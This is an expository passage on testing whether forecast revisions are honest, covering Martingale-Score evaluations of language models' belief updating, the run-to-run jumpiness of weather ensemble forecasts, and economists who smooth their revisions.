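| Forecaster | Movement after the news | Movement when the outcome is known | Total ÷ opening uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.16 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Static | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Partial mover | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.68 |

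The test catches the partial mover but passes the static forecaster, who ignored the news completely. Augenblick and Rabin accept this and point out that an honest person may have missed the news. That excuse doesn't apply to a model when the evaluator has put the news in its prompt.

Noise causes the opposite problem. If each forecast contains a random error with variance v, the average excess movement rises by 2v per revision. GPT-5.1's forecasts had a variance of about 0.011 between runs, which would add 0.022, more than the volunteers' entire excess of 0.014. An evaluator who ran such a model once on each date could conclude that it overreacts to news more than people do, even if its average forecasts were perfect. Averaging several runs on each date would remove most of this effect.

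### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test language models with a simpler statistic. They fit a straight line to many questions,

change in belief = a + M × prior belief + error,

and call the slope M the Martingale Score. It equals the covariance between the change and the prior belief, divided by the variance of the prior belief. If the expected change is zero at every prior belief, the covariance is zero and so is M. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which the researchers call belief entrenchment.

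The study used three kinds of question. The first was forecasting questions from Metaculus and the betting site Polymarket. The second was opinions posted on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own views. For the third, a model read the abstract and reviews of a paper submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and decided whether to accept it.

The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and the Scout and Maverick versions of Meta's Llama 4. Each worked under three conditions: no special instructions, instructions to think critically, and instructions to argue only for its existing belief. In each condition, the model either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of itself. Six models under three conditions give 18 settings for each combination of question type and reasoning method.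 The averages below come from the individual scores in the paper.

| Questions | Chain of thought: positive scores | Chain of thought: average | Debate: positive scores | Debate: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 18 of 18 | 0.04 | 6 of 18 | −0.01 |
| Opinions | 18 of 18 | 0.10 | 17 of 18 | 0.07 |
| Paper reviews | 15 of 18 | 0.06 | 18 of 18 | 0.14 |

With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 scores were positive, 48 of them significantly so. The three negative scores all came from paper reviews with the instruction to argue only for the existing belief, an instruction that should have produced the most entrenchment. None of the 18 debate scores on forecasting questions differed significantly from zero.

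The scores measure the change per reasoning step. With a score of 0.04, a belief that starts at 80% rises by about two percentage points more at each step than one that starts at 30%. The difference is small, but it can add up over a long chain of reasoning.

On the forecasting questions, Martingale Scores further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores. With chain of thought, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score slightly worse than 0.25. He and colleagues did not find this link on paper reviews, perhaps because acceptance decisions are themselves noisy. They describe the link in forecasting as causal, but it comes from comparing settings, and a bad way of reasoning could worsen both scores without one causing the other.

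The beliefs in this study also come from a judge model, GPT-4o, rather than from numbers the models stated. GPT-4o read each chain of reasoning and gave its own probability for the answer after each step. Other judge models' readings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.78, and those of two people, who each rated about 20 problems, correlated at 0.88 and 0.72. This agreement shows that the readings are repeatable, but all the judges could share a bias. Suppose a model's belief is 80% throughout, but its first paragraph reveals little, so the judge starts at 60% and rises to 80% as it reads on. If the judge's estimates of low beliefs fall in the same way, the score is positive even though the model's beliefs never changed.

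### What a score of zero can hide

A forecaster who ignores all news gets a perfect Martingale Score, because their forecasts never change and the fitted slope is therefore zero.

Noise in the measured prior lowers the slope, because a random error that raises the measured prior also lowers the measured change. For a forecaster with no real bias, the slope becomes minus the variance of the noise divided by the total variance of the measured priors. If the standard deviation is 0.2 for beliefs across questions and 0.1 for the noise, the slope is −0.01 ÷ 0.05, or −0.2. Noise of only four percentage points would hide an average score of 0.04. The positive scores that He and colleagues found may therefore understate the real pattern.

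The same effect makes negative scores hard to interpret. An unbiased agent whose stated beliefs are noisy would have a negative slope, but *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the score to agents choosing experiments, treats such a slope as overreaction.

Pooling questions adds the assumption that the forecaster is calibrated. The martingale property holds on average under the forecaster's own probabilities, but it holds on average across real questions only if those probabilities are right. Suppose a forecaster opens at 0.7 for events that happen 90% of the time and at 0.3 for events that happen 10% of the time, then corrects the forecasts to 0.9 and 0.1. The correction improves the Brier score, but the Martingale Score is 1 because the high forecasts rose and the low ones fell. These revisions were predictable because the opening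 forecasts were too cautious. Without them, the Martingale Score would have been zero.

One way to avoid this assumption is to let the model generate the news. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tests whether a model's predictions stay the same, on average, after the model adds examples sampled from its own predictions. The weights in that average are then the model's own probabilities, as the proof requires. According to He and colleagues, the results were evidence against the idea that models learn from examples in a Bayesian way.

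All these tests check for predictable revisions, which mean that either the earlier or the later forecasts could have been better. A lack of predictable revisions doesn't show that a model used the evidence available to it. To test that, an evaluator has to supply the evidence and have some idea of how far it should move the forecast.

### Using a crowd as the benchmark

Yuan and colleagues used human forecasters as the benchmark for how far a forecast should move, with 1,613 pairs of questions and news collected from Metaculus. They took a new comment on a question as a sign that something had happened, then searched for articles from the week before it and kept the one closest in meaning to the comment. Every question had at least 100 individual forecasts. They tested three small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek R1 and the ordinary version of each.

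The models' forecasts moved in the same direction as the crowd's (up, down or no change) in only 22% to 35% of cases. The reasoning models did better than their ordinary counterparts. When the researchers asked directly whether the news should raise or lower the forecast, agreement rose to 47% and 49% for the two larger reasoning models. When these two were given all the news since the question opened, instead of only the latest item, their probability forecasts agreed with the crowd less often, by about three percentage points. Telling the models the crowd's current forecast didn't help either.

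Some of the disagreement comes from the method. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not express a small change, but the researchers counted even the smallest movement by the crowd as a change of direction. The crowd's revision also covered everything that had happened since the question opened, while in the main test the model saw only one news item. A model that responded correctly to that item could therefore appear to underreact.

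The size of the shortfall is also uncertain because Yuan and colleagues rescaled the crowd's forecasts. Their formula leaves 50% unchanged but turns 90% into 70% and 100% into 73%. If a model and the crowd both forecast 90%, they would therefore appear to differ by 20 percentage points.

The crowd is a useful but imperfect standard. As evidence of its quality, Yuan and colleagues report that about half of the observed frequencies on Metaculus fell within a 90% interval around perfect calibration, but about nine tenths should have if the crowd were perfectly calibrated. Individual volunteers in Augenblick and Rabin's study changed their forecasts too much, although averaging many people's forecasts may cancel some of the excess movement.

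Crowds also no longer clearly outperform models. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, prediction-market prices had a Brier score of 0.187 and GPT-5 had 0.184 on 1,367 events, about three quarters of them in sport. The difference is within the margin of error, and GPT-5 had the market prices as input. Several models beat the market when the outcome was far off, but the market overtook them near the end because its prices reflected breaking news faster. A market is therefore a better guide to how quickly forecasts should respond to late news than its overall score suggests.

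### Using outcomes as the benchmark

With enough questions, an evaluator can judge the size of revisions from the outcomes, without a crowd. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) built 96,000 biological hypotheses from published data. The hypotheses concern how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes those cells need to survive, and which genetic variants affect human traits. Half are true by the researchers' criteria. For 256 test hypotheses in each field, a model stated a probability before seeing any evidence and again after each of up to 16 related experimental results.

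The researchers measured each revision by its effect on the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true to how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. For the bill, a ratio of 3.5 turned odds of 2 to 3 (40%) into 7 to 3 (70%). The logarithm of this ratio is called the weight of evidence. Among cases with similar starting beliefs, the researchers compared the weight implied by the model's revision with how much more often the hypothesis was true. When the second is plotted against the first, a slope of 1 means that revisions were the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means that they were too large.

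All the models had slopes below 1, which indicates overreaction. The slope was 0.13 for Qwen3-30B, an open model, when it answered without reasoning. When this model tripled its odds for a hypothesis, the actual odds were typically only about 15% higher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had slopes closer to 1. Noise in the stated probabilities would also lower the slope, so it may explain some of the apparent overreaction.

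Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 for a constant 50%. Igoe and colleagues then trained versions of Qwen3 on proper scores. The version with the best Brier score, 0.177, outputs a probability directly instead of writing it in words. But its slope was only 0.41, while another trained version with a worse Brier score reached 0.89, so a model can be accurate overall and still revise by the wrong amount.

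These findings show that the models used the evidence, which a good Martingale Score does not show. Every model gave more probability to the correct answer as it saw more results, and on average raised its forecast after supporting results and lowered it after contrary ones.

Yuan and colleagues found that revisions were too small, while Igoe and colleagues found that they were too large. The studies used different models and benchmarks, but the strength of the evidence may also help explain the difference. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Many of the biological results were only loosely related to the hypothesis, while the news items came from moments when forecasters had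 found something to discuss. Neither study tested this explanation, but if it is right, a model could pass a test of average movement while revising too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence.

### The order of the evidence

Igoe and colleagues also gave models the same results in a different order. The information is identical, so the final probability should be too. This wouldn't hold for undated news items, where the order may be the only sign of which is more recent.

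Of the three trained versions, the one with the best Brier score had the largest order effect. It gave more weight to earlier evidence, enough to move a 50% forecast to about 56%. Letting a model reason before answering reduced this bias by about half that amount, both before and after training.

The researchers also paired a supporting result with a matching contrary one. If the two results are independent, their joint effect on the log odds should equal the sum of their separate effects. For the untrained Qwen3 answering without reasoning, the joint effect differed from that sum by a factor of 5.7 in the odds. Training on the Brier score reduced this factor to less than 1.3 in the two versions that write their probability in words, but the factor was still 2.6 in the version with the best Brier score.

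## Weather forecasts that change from run to run

Weather centres forecast the same day several times before it arrives, and people who rely on the forecasts complain when they keep changing. Meteorologists have therefore studied whether a forecast that stays the same deserves more trust than one that changes, a question that also matters for AI evaluations.

### How successive forecasts come to differ

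A global weather centre typically runs its model every 6 to 12 hours. As Richardson (2024) explains in *Evaluating the consistency of ensemble forecasts*, each run starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state that includes the latest observations, so newer forecasts are better on average. But small errors in the starting estimate can grow quickly, so a new forecast is sometimes worse than the one it replaces.

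To show this uncertainty, centres run ensembles like those in the earlier rain examples. One member, the control, starts from the best estimate, and usually 20 to 50 others start close to it. The ensemble's spread is how much its members differ, and the ensemble mean is their average.

Richardson's definition of consistency allows ensembles to change. Suppose Monday's ensemble predicts that a tropical cyclone will come ashore somewhere in Texas. If Tuesday's ensemble narrows the landfall to part of the Texas coast, the two forecasts are consistent. If it moves the landfall to Florida, which no member predicted on Monday, they are inconsistent, because Monday's ensemble should have included that possibility. This standard permits honest updating, since new observations should rule out some outcomes and leave others.

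ECMWF's *Jumpiness*, a page in its guide for forecasters, describes three patterns in successive forecasts for the same day. A jump is a sudden large change, a trend is a movement in one direction, and a flip-flop alternates between higher and lower values.

### Measuring jumpiness

Zsótér, Buizza and Richardson, in *Forecast Inconsistencies*, compare maps from two runs, 12 hours apart, that forecast the same moment. Their inconsistency index is

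I = D ÷ ½(s₁ + s₂),

where D is the average difference between the two maps over a region, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the values on each map. One of their maps shows the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, a common summary of large-scale weather. If the new map is 60 metres higher on average and the standard deviations are 110 and 130 metres, the index is 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviations makes it fairer to compare a single run with an ensemble mean, whose map is smoother.

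A flip occurs when the size of the index exceeds half its typical value for that kind of forecast, and a flip-flop occurs when two flips in a row go in opposite directions. The study applied these measures to forecasts up to two weeks ahead from ECMWF and the UK Met Office, issued between February 2007 and August 2009. Over north-western Europe, forecasts changed more at longer ranges, and the ensemble mean changed less than the control forecast. The two had similar numbers of flips, but the ensemble mean had noticeably fewer flip-flops. The threshold for a flip depends on how much each forecast usually changes, so two forecasts can have similar numbers of flips but change by different amounts.

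The ensemble mean leaves out the spread, so Richardson, Cloke and Pappenberger (2020), in *Evaluation of the consistency of ECMWF ensemble forecasts*, used a measure that compares all the members. For two ensembles f and g, the divergence is

d(f, g) = A(f, g) − ½A(f, f) − ½A(g, g),

where A(f, g) is the average distance between a member of f and a member of g, and A(f, f) is the average distance between two members of f. Identical ensembles have a divergence of zero. If each ensemble has only one member, the divergence is the gap between the two forecasts. An ensemble that narrows without shifting also registers a change.

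To detect flip-flops, the researchers average the divergence between successive forecasts. They then divide the divergence between the first and last forecasts by the number of changes and subtract the result from that average. The table shows this divergence index for ECMWF's own examples of the three patterns.

| Pattern | Successive forecasts (°C) | Average change | Divergence index |
|---|---|---|---|
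| Trend | 18, 16, 16, 15, 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Jump | 17, 16, 15, 22 | 3 | 1.33 |
| Flip-flop | 17, 13, 16, 12, 18 | 4.25 | 4 |

The researchers studied ECMWF forecasts of two large-scale pressure patterns that affect European weather, the North Atlantic Oscillation and European blocking. The forecasts were occasionally very inconsistent from run to run, and the largest inconsistencies tended to occur seven to nine days ahead. The researchers warn that an apparent flip-flop in a single index may hide a more complicated change in the forecast.

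*AICON* (2026), which describes a machine-learning weather model, uses an index that adds up only the changes that move a forecast further from what actually happened. Most honest revisions therefore receive no penalty. In the earlier example of a belief that moves from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1, only one revision in ten moves away from the outcome, so the average penalty is 0.04 instead of 0.4. But a forecast that never changes still gets the best possible score, zero.

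### Jumpiness and accuracy in cyclone forecasts

If forecasts that changed little from run to run were more accurate, users could treat stability as a sign of confidence. Richardson, Cloke and colleagues tested this in *Jumpiness in Ensemble Forecasts of Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Tracks* (2024), using ensembles from ECMWF, the Met Office and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP). They used 139 cases from the 2019 to 2021 hurricane seasons, each with at least six successive forecasts of a storm's position at a given time. They measured only sideways distance from the storm's actual track, because that distance matters most for predicting where the storm comes ashore.

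The ensemble mean typically moved 80 to 90 km between a forecast five days ahead and its update 12 hours later. It moved about 50 km between forecasts 72 and 60 hours ahead. The table shows how strongly a forecast's error correlated with its change since the previous run and with its spread.

| Error compared with | 72 hours ahead | 84 hours ahead | 96 hours ahead | 108 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
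| ECMWF, change | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| ECMWF, spread | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Met Office, change | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Met Office, spread | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| NCEP, change | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.19 |
| NCEP, spread | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

Spread was the better guide to error in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Richardson and colleagues conclude that there is no link between jumpiness and skill and advise users to judge confidence by the spread and the forecast probabilities.

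The average change over a whole sequence of forecasts had a correlation of 0.54 to 0.67 with the average error. But a sequence that starts far from the truth has to change a lot to end up near it, and users can't know the total change until the last forecast arrives. The divergence index, which removes the overall trend to measure flip-flopping, had a correlation with error of −0.30 for ECMWF and NCEP and about zero for the Met Office, so flip-flopping was not a sign of larger errors.

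Hurricane Laura, which hit Louisiana on 27 August 2020, had ECMWF's jumpiest forecasts. Between 22 and 24 August, the ensemble alternated between the western and central Gulf coast as the most likely landfall, then settled on the western side. The storm's actual position lay within the range of every ECMWF ensemble except one on 25 August, after the forecasts had settled, so a user who took the new agreement between runs as a sign of certainty would have been misled.

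Forecasts can be both jumpy and skilful. Richardson, Cloke and colleagues (2025), in *Skill and consistency of ECMWF forecasts of Atlantic tropical cyclone genesis*, examined forecasts of where and when storms form. In half of the observed cases, the ensemble gave a first indication at least seven days ahead, although strong signals often appeared less than three days ahead. Forecasts were jumpiest in the central and eastern Atlantic, where they were also more skilful, and when the first signal came early. If the first sign of a storm appears only shortly before it forms, there is no earlier signal to revise. Some of the jumpiness in the eastern Atlantic may also come from a model bias, because simulated storms tended to strengthen too early there.

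Similar results hold for ordinary weather. Zsótér and colleagues grouped forecasts from nine summer months by the number of consecutive flips and, separately, by ensemble spread. Spread predicted error well, but flips were only weakly related to it. ECMWF's guide says to regard an unchanged forecast as "fortuitous rather than definitive". Successive runs use the same model and much of the same information, so they can make the same mistake, as repeated runs of a language model can.

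### Noise or new observations

A forecast can change because new observations have arrived or because the forecasting system is noisy. Comparing forecasting centres helps to tell which. If unusual weather or a change in the available observations caused the big jumps, several centres should jump on the same cases. In the cyclone-track study, the jumpiest cases almost always differed between centres, and only one case was extreme for two centres by the divergence index. Richardson and colleagues therefore suspect flaws in individual models, or ensembles too small to represent all possible outcomes.

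Improvements to the ensembles support this explanation. NCEP's system was the jumpiest until September 2020, when the centre introduced a new model, increased the ensemble from 21 members to 31 and corrected a spread that had been too small. Its jumpiness then fell to about the level of the other two. The Met Office's system also became about as stable as ECMWF's after an upgrade in 2019. Both centres made their forecasts more stable by representing uncertainty better, without holding any forecast close to the previous one.

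But noise doesn't explain most of the ordinary movement. Richardson and colleagues scored the forecasts with a proper score for quantities. On average, the divergence between successive forecasts was about equal to the improvement in this score, especially for ECMWF. Honest updating should produce this match, just as it makes squared revisions equal the improvement in the Brier score on average. Noise would have added movement without improving the score. Because the match holds only on average, a few extreme jumps could still be mostly noise.

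The direction of changes can also help distinguish honest updating from random noise. According to ECMWF's guide, the latest of three successive forecasts continues the previous change about half of the time and reverses it the rest. Honest updating gives the same result if new information is equally likely to raise or lower a forecast. If the forecasts were only random noise around a fixed value, two thirds of the changes would be reversals, because the second forecast would be equally likely to be the highest, the lowest or in between, and the first two cases produce a reversal.

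### When agreement between runs is informative

Agreement between runs contains some information, particularly if each run gives only a single forecast. ECMWF's guide reports three years of forecasts for Volkel in the Netherlands, made about four days ahead, of whether more than 2 mm of rain would fall in a day. When the latest run predicted rain but the two before it did not, it rained 36% of the time. When all three predicted rain, it rained 74% of the time. The order mattered too. When two of the three runs predicted rain, it rained 44% or 47% of the time if the latest run was one of them, but 30% if it was not. Each of these three figures comes from 43 cases or fewer. When only the oldest run predicted rain, it rained 15% of the time. The older runs evidently acted as extra members of a small ensemble, but they deserved less weight than the latest one.

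In *Is considering (in)consistency between runs so useless for weather forecasting?*, Marchal, Bouttier and Nuissier (2025) looked for similar information in runs that were already ensembles. They used AROME-EPS, a regional French system with 17 members that runs four times a day. They compared about a year of its next-day rain forecasts, starting in July 2022, with observations around 164 weather stations. Whenever the latest run gave a nonzero chance of rain above some threshold, they counted how many of the three earlier runs had also done so.

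The latest run tended to overestimate the risk if none of the three earlier runs had shown it, and to underestimate it if all three had, especially when the latest run gave a low probability. The researchers fitted a statistical correction that used both the latest probability and the number of earlier runs showing the risk. For more than 30 mm of rain, the correction raised a 20% forecast to 30% if the risk had appeared in every run, and cut it almost to zero if the risk was new. This made the forecasts more reliable, while a correction based on the latest probability alone performed poorly.

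Small ensembles could produce this pattern even if the weather outlook never changed. Suppose the true chance of heavy rain is 2% on half of the days and 12% on the other half, and members are independent draws. A 17-member run is about equally likely on both kinds of day to have exactly one member with heavy rain, which gives a forecast of 6%. If each of the three earlier runs also had at least one such member, the true chance is almost certainly 12%. If none did, it is almost certainly 2%. Counting earlier runs improves the forecast here because it averages out noise, which is all that changes between runs.

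Marchal and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and expect persistence to be less useful with a larger ensemble. But they found similar biases when they pooled all four runs into one ensemble, which is harder to explain by sampling alone. Members of the same run may share errors. If so, agreement between runs is stronger evidence than agreement within one. Zsótér and colleagues found that the control forecast and ensemble mean from one centre jumped together much more often than forecasts from different centres did, which is compatible with shared errors.

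The correction improved only the forecasts' reliability. It didn't change how well they distinguished days with heavy rain from days without it, a property related to resolution. The clearest results also depended on counting rain anywhere within 25 km of a station. At exact locations, forecasts of heavy rain were too rare for the researchers to judge thresholds such as 30 mm.

### Why forecasters hold back changes

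Frequent changes are a problem for users because some precautions are expensive or hard to reverse. Pappenberger and Cloke (2011), in *HESS Opinions*, describe flood forecasts that change so much between runs that they lead to different decisions about warnings. They ask whether inconsistency is a curse or a blessing, and whether it is "a totally undesirable property". Richardson cites a simulation by McLay in which jumpier forecasts led to higher costs for the decision-maker, and a survey in which US warning coordinators called inconsistency a key problem that affected their credibility.

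Richardson reports, citing a 2007 study by Broad and colleagues, that tropical cyclone forecasters tend to adjust their predictions to limit jumpiness. They want to avoid a "windshield-wiper effect", in which the predicted track swings one way and then back. If the model's track shifts by 80 km, the forecaster might shift the official one by 40 km and wait for the next run.

If the next run confirms the shift, the official track has to move again in the same direction. ECMWF's guide acknowledges this danger and says that following the latest forecast minimises error in the long run. It says that holding back sacrifices accuracy to improve how customers perceive and act on forecasts, and calls this "psychology not statistics". Yet the guide also says that a weighted average of recent forecasts is better than the latest one when each run gives only a single value. The two pieces of advice are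 compatible only if averaging removes more noise than new information, which is more likely for single runs than for a large ensemble.

Delaying an update can also damage the trust that the delay is meant to protect. In October 2016, forecasters in Washington State warned of destructive winds on a Saturday. By late Friday the chance of an extreme storm was clearly falling, but forecasters did not immediately downgrade the public forecast. The extreme winds never came, and critics called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

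In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (2020), Burgeno and Joslyn tested how much a changed forecast reduces trust. Psychology students saw snow forecasts on a simulated Monday and Tuesday, then advised schools whether to close on Wednesday. They rated their trust from 1 to 6 after learning how much snow had fallen.

| Experiment | Participants | Trust lost if forecast changed | Trust lost if forecast was wrong | Trust when changed but right | Trust when unchanged but wrong |
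|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 3.25 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 162 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 3.29 | 3.10 |
| 3 | 158 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 3.21 | 3.11 |

Changing a forecast reduced participants' trust, but getting it wrong reduced their trust more. Participants trusted a changed forecast that proved right more than an unchanged one that proved wrong, although the difference was not significant in the third experiment. They also gave the newer forecast much more weight in their own estimates.

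Forecast changes also affected decisions. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was 4 inches, below the 6-inch threshold for closing schools, participants closed them 23% of the time if the forecast had changed and 9% of the time if it had not. They treated the change as a sign of uncertainty, even though the experimenters had made changed forecasts right as often as unchanged ones.

The loss of trust disappeared with more realistic forecasts. Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, gave 398 students 130 pairs of forecasts, mostly from records of a 2017 snowstorm in the eastern United States. Each inch of change between forecasts raised the odds of a higher trust rating by about 8%. Each inch of error raised the odds of a lower rating by about 15%. The researchers suggest that changes alerted people to uncertainty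 and made them more cautious.

Half of the participants also saw the probability of at least 6 inches of snow. They trusted the forecasts more than the other participants did, lost less trust when the forecasts were wrong, and made slightly better decisions. Forecasters who worry about their credibility can therefore publish the uncertainty with the new forecast instead of delaying the change.

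## Economic forecasters who smooth their revisions

Like some weather forecasters, economists who forecast for banks and businesses are tempted to hold back revisions because their clients notice when a forecast changes. Surveys have recorded individual economists' successive forecasts since 1968, so researchers can check whether economists revise their forecasts as much as the news justifies.

### Predicting one revision from the last

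Many of these surveys collect fixed-event forecasts, meaning repeated forecasts of the same quantity. The company Consensus Economics asks its forecasters every month to predict GDP growth in the current calendar year and the next. Each forecaster therefore makes 24 forecasts for a given year, from January of the year before to December of the year itself, and has 23 chances to revise.

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed a test for such sequences. By the martingale property, nobody should be able to predict an honest forecaster's next revision from the previous one. Researchers usually check this by fitting a straight line to many revisions,

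revision = a + b × previous revision + error,

where b should be zero.

Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 2% and then receives news that justifies 3%. An honest forecaster publishes 3% at once. Another, who dislikes large changes, raises the forecast over three months, by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points.

| Month | Honest forecast | Honest revision | Smoothed forecast | Smoothed revision |
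|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | | 2.0 | |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |

If good and bad news are equally common, b is the sum of the products of each revision and the one before it, divided by the sum of the squared earlier revisions. For the smoothed forecasts, the products are 0.15, 0.06 and 0, which sum to 0.21, and the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which sum to 0.38. So b is 0.21/0.38, or about 0.55, and a one-point rise in the forecast this month predicts a further rise of about half a point next month. For the honest forecasts, every product is zero, so b is zero.

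The value of b is the same if independent news of this size arrives every month. The smoothed forecasts then look much steadier, with an average squared revision of 0.38 instead of 1. But they always lack half of the latest month's news and a fifth of the previous month's, which adds 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29 to their average squared error.

A second version of the test compares each revision with the error that remains after it. In the example, the forecast is still 0.5 too low after the first revision and 0.2 too low after the second, which gives a slope of 0.82. A positive slope means forecasters underreacted, and a negative one means they overreacted. The first version is easier to apply in one respect, because it uses only revisions. Statistical agencies keep correcting GDP figures, and the second version requires researchers to decide which figure was the true outcome.

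Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and revisions were positively correlated in 50 of them. A few years earlier, *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) had examined about 1,200 revisions made between 1978 and 1982 to the forecasts of four major forecasters and to their average. The forecasts absorbed news slowly, which Nordhaus and Durlauf thought was consistent with an aversion to "Inconsistency", meaning large, rapid changes.

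### How revisions affect a reputation

Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996), in *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, considered a strategic reason why a professional might publish a forecast that someone else could improve by looking at last month's revision. Clients can't judge a forecaster's accuracy until the outcome arrives, but they can see how the forecasts change in the meantime.

If able forecasters have good information from the start, their first forecasts are closer to the truth than those of weaker forecasters and need less correction. Clients who know this will treat a large revision as a sign of low ability.

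Suppose, for illustration, that half of all forecasters are able, and that able forecasters make a large revision in 20% of years and weak forecasters in 60%. By Bayes' rule, a client who sees a large revision should put the chance that the forecaster is able at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25%. If there is no large revision, the chance is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 67%. A weak forecaster whose news justifies a large revision can therefore keep the better reputation by publishing a small one.

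A small shortfall reduces the forecaster's accuracy only a little and a large one reduces it much more, as under a squared consistency penalty. The reward for imitation also shrinks when clients expect it. If weak forecasters cut their large revisions from 60% of years to 40%, the client's two estimates become 33% and 57%, and a forecaster gains less by hiding the next large revision. The forecaster therefore compromises between the honest forecast and the one that would look able.

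Economists call this explanation rational stubbornness. It depends on able forecasters revising less than weak ones, which they don't always do. A forecaster who learns nothing all year has no reason to revise, while one who hears important news before anyone else may revise a lot. If clients associate large revisions with ability, a weak forecaster gains by exaggerating revisions. *Learning from Experts* (2008) describes a model by Prendergast and Stole in which the same expert exaggerates changes at first to look well informed and later avoids them because able experts change little.

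Rewarding accuracy weakens forecasters' incentive to stick to their first forecasts but may not remove it. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025) models an expert who receives a second signal that contradicts her first forecast. She considers which answer is more likely to be correct and how the market will judge a revision in each case. A reward for being correct makes a weaker expert less willing to repeat her first forecast. But if the reward is small, there can still be an equilibrium in which experts always repeat their first forecasts.

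Ehrbeck and Waldmann's own data did not support the strategic explanation. The forecasts were biased towards the habits of forecasters with large errors, whereas imitating able forecasters should have biased them towards the habits of those with small errors. Ehrbeck and Waldmann concluded that the evidence fitted behavioural explanations, in which forecasters misjudge the news rather than hide their opinion of it.

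### Evidence for stubbornness

Peterson (2001), in *Rational Bias In Yield Curve Forecasts*, studied individual forecasts of bond yields in the Blue Chip survey of financial institutions from 1987 to 1996. Forecasters gave too much weight to their own previous forecasts, and those who revised too little also had larger errors. The strength of the pattern varied with the forecast horizon and the bond's maturity.

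Peterson concludes that weaker forecasters were imitating better ones, perhaps to fool their clients. But revising too little makes forecasts less accurate whatever the motive, so forecasters who were just slow to revise would also have larger errors.

A better test would compare situations where a large revision hurts a forecaster's reputation with situations where it doesn't. Deschamps and Ioannidis (2013) made this comparison in *Can rational stubbornness explain forecast biases?*, using professional forecasts of GDP growth in the G7 countries from 1989 to 2010. Forecasters underreacted more when large revisions were a strong sign of low ability, and were less likely to underreact when the size of revisions was unrelated to ability. Slowness to process news would not obviously explain this difference. But the comparison is observational, and the situations may also differ in other ways,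 such as the quality of early economic data.

Concern for reputation can also make forecasters less cautious. *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (1995) found that economists made more radical forecasts as they became older and more established, and that their accuracy declined as a result. It attributes this change to reputation. Evaluators therefore can't assume that forecasters who care about their reputations are too timid.

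### Averages that move more slowly than their members

Much of the evidence for slow revision comes from consensus forecasts, which average all the forecasts in a survey. According to *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, an influential 2015 paper by Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that US inflation forecasts tended to remain too low even after being revised upward. They attribute this to limited information, and economists have two main theories of how limited information slows revisions.

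In the first, called sticky information, forecasters update only occasionally because gathering news takes time and effort. If half of them update in any quarter, and those who do revise fully, news that warrants a one-point revision shifts the average forecast by 0.5 points in the first quarter, 0.25 in the second and 0.125 in the third. Each shift is half the previous one, so the slope in Nordhaus's test is 0.5, even though no forecaster has spread a revision over several quarters.

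In the second, called noisy information, all forecasters update constantly, but each sees a different, imperfect signal. If the noise in the signal varies as much as the news, the best response is to revise by half the size of the signal. Across many forecasters the noise cancels out, so one point of good news produces an average signal of one point but an average revision of only half a point. The average forecast therefore underreacts, even though each forecaster has made the best use of the one signal they saw.

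Averaging can even hide overreaction. If the same forecasters move 0.7 of the way instead of 0.5, each of them revises too far, and the slope of an individual's errors on revisions is −0.2/0.7, or −0.29. But the average still moves only 0.7 points for every point of news, and its slope is 0.3/0.7, or +0.43. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues found this combination in US forecasts of 16 economic and financial variables (*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, 2017). For most of them, the consensus underreacted while the typical individual overreacted. They offer the psychological explanation that people exaggerate the chance of whatever outcome the latest news has made more likely.

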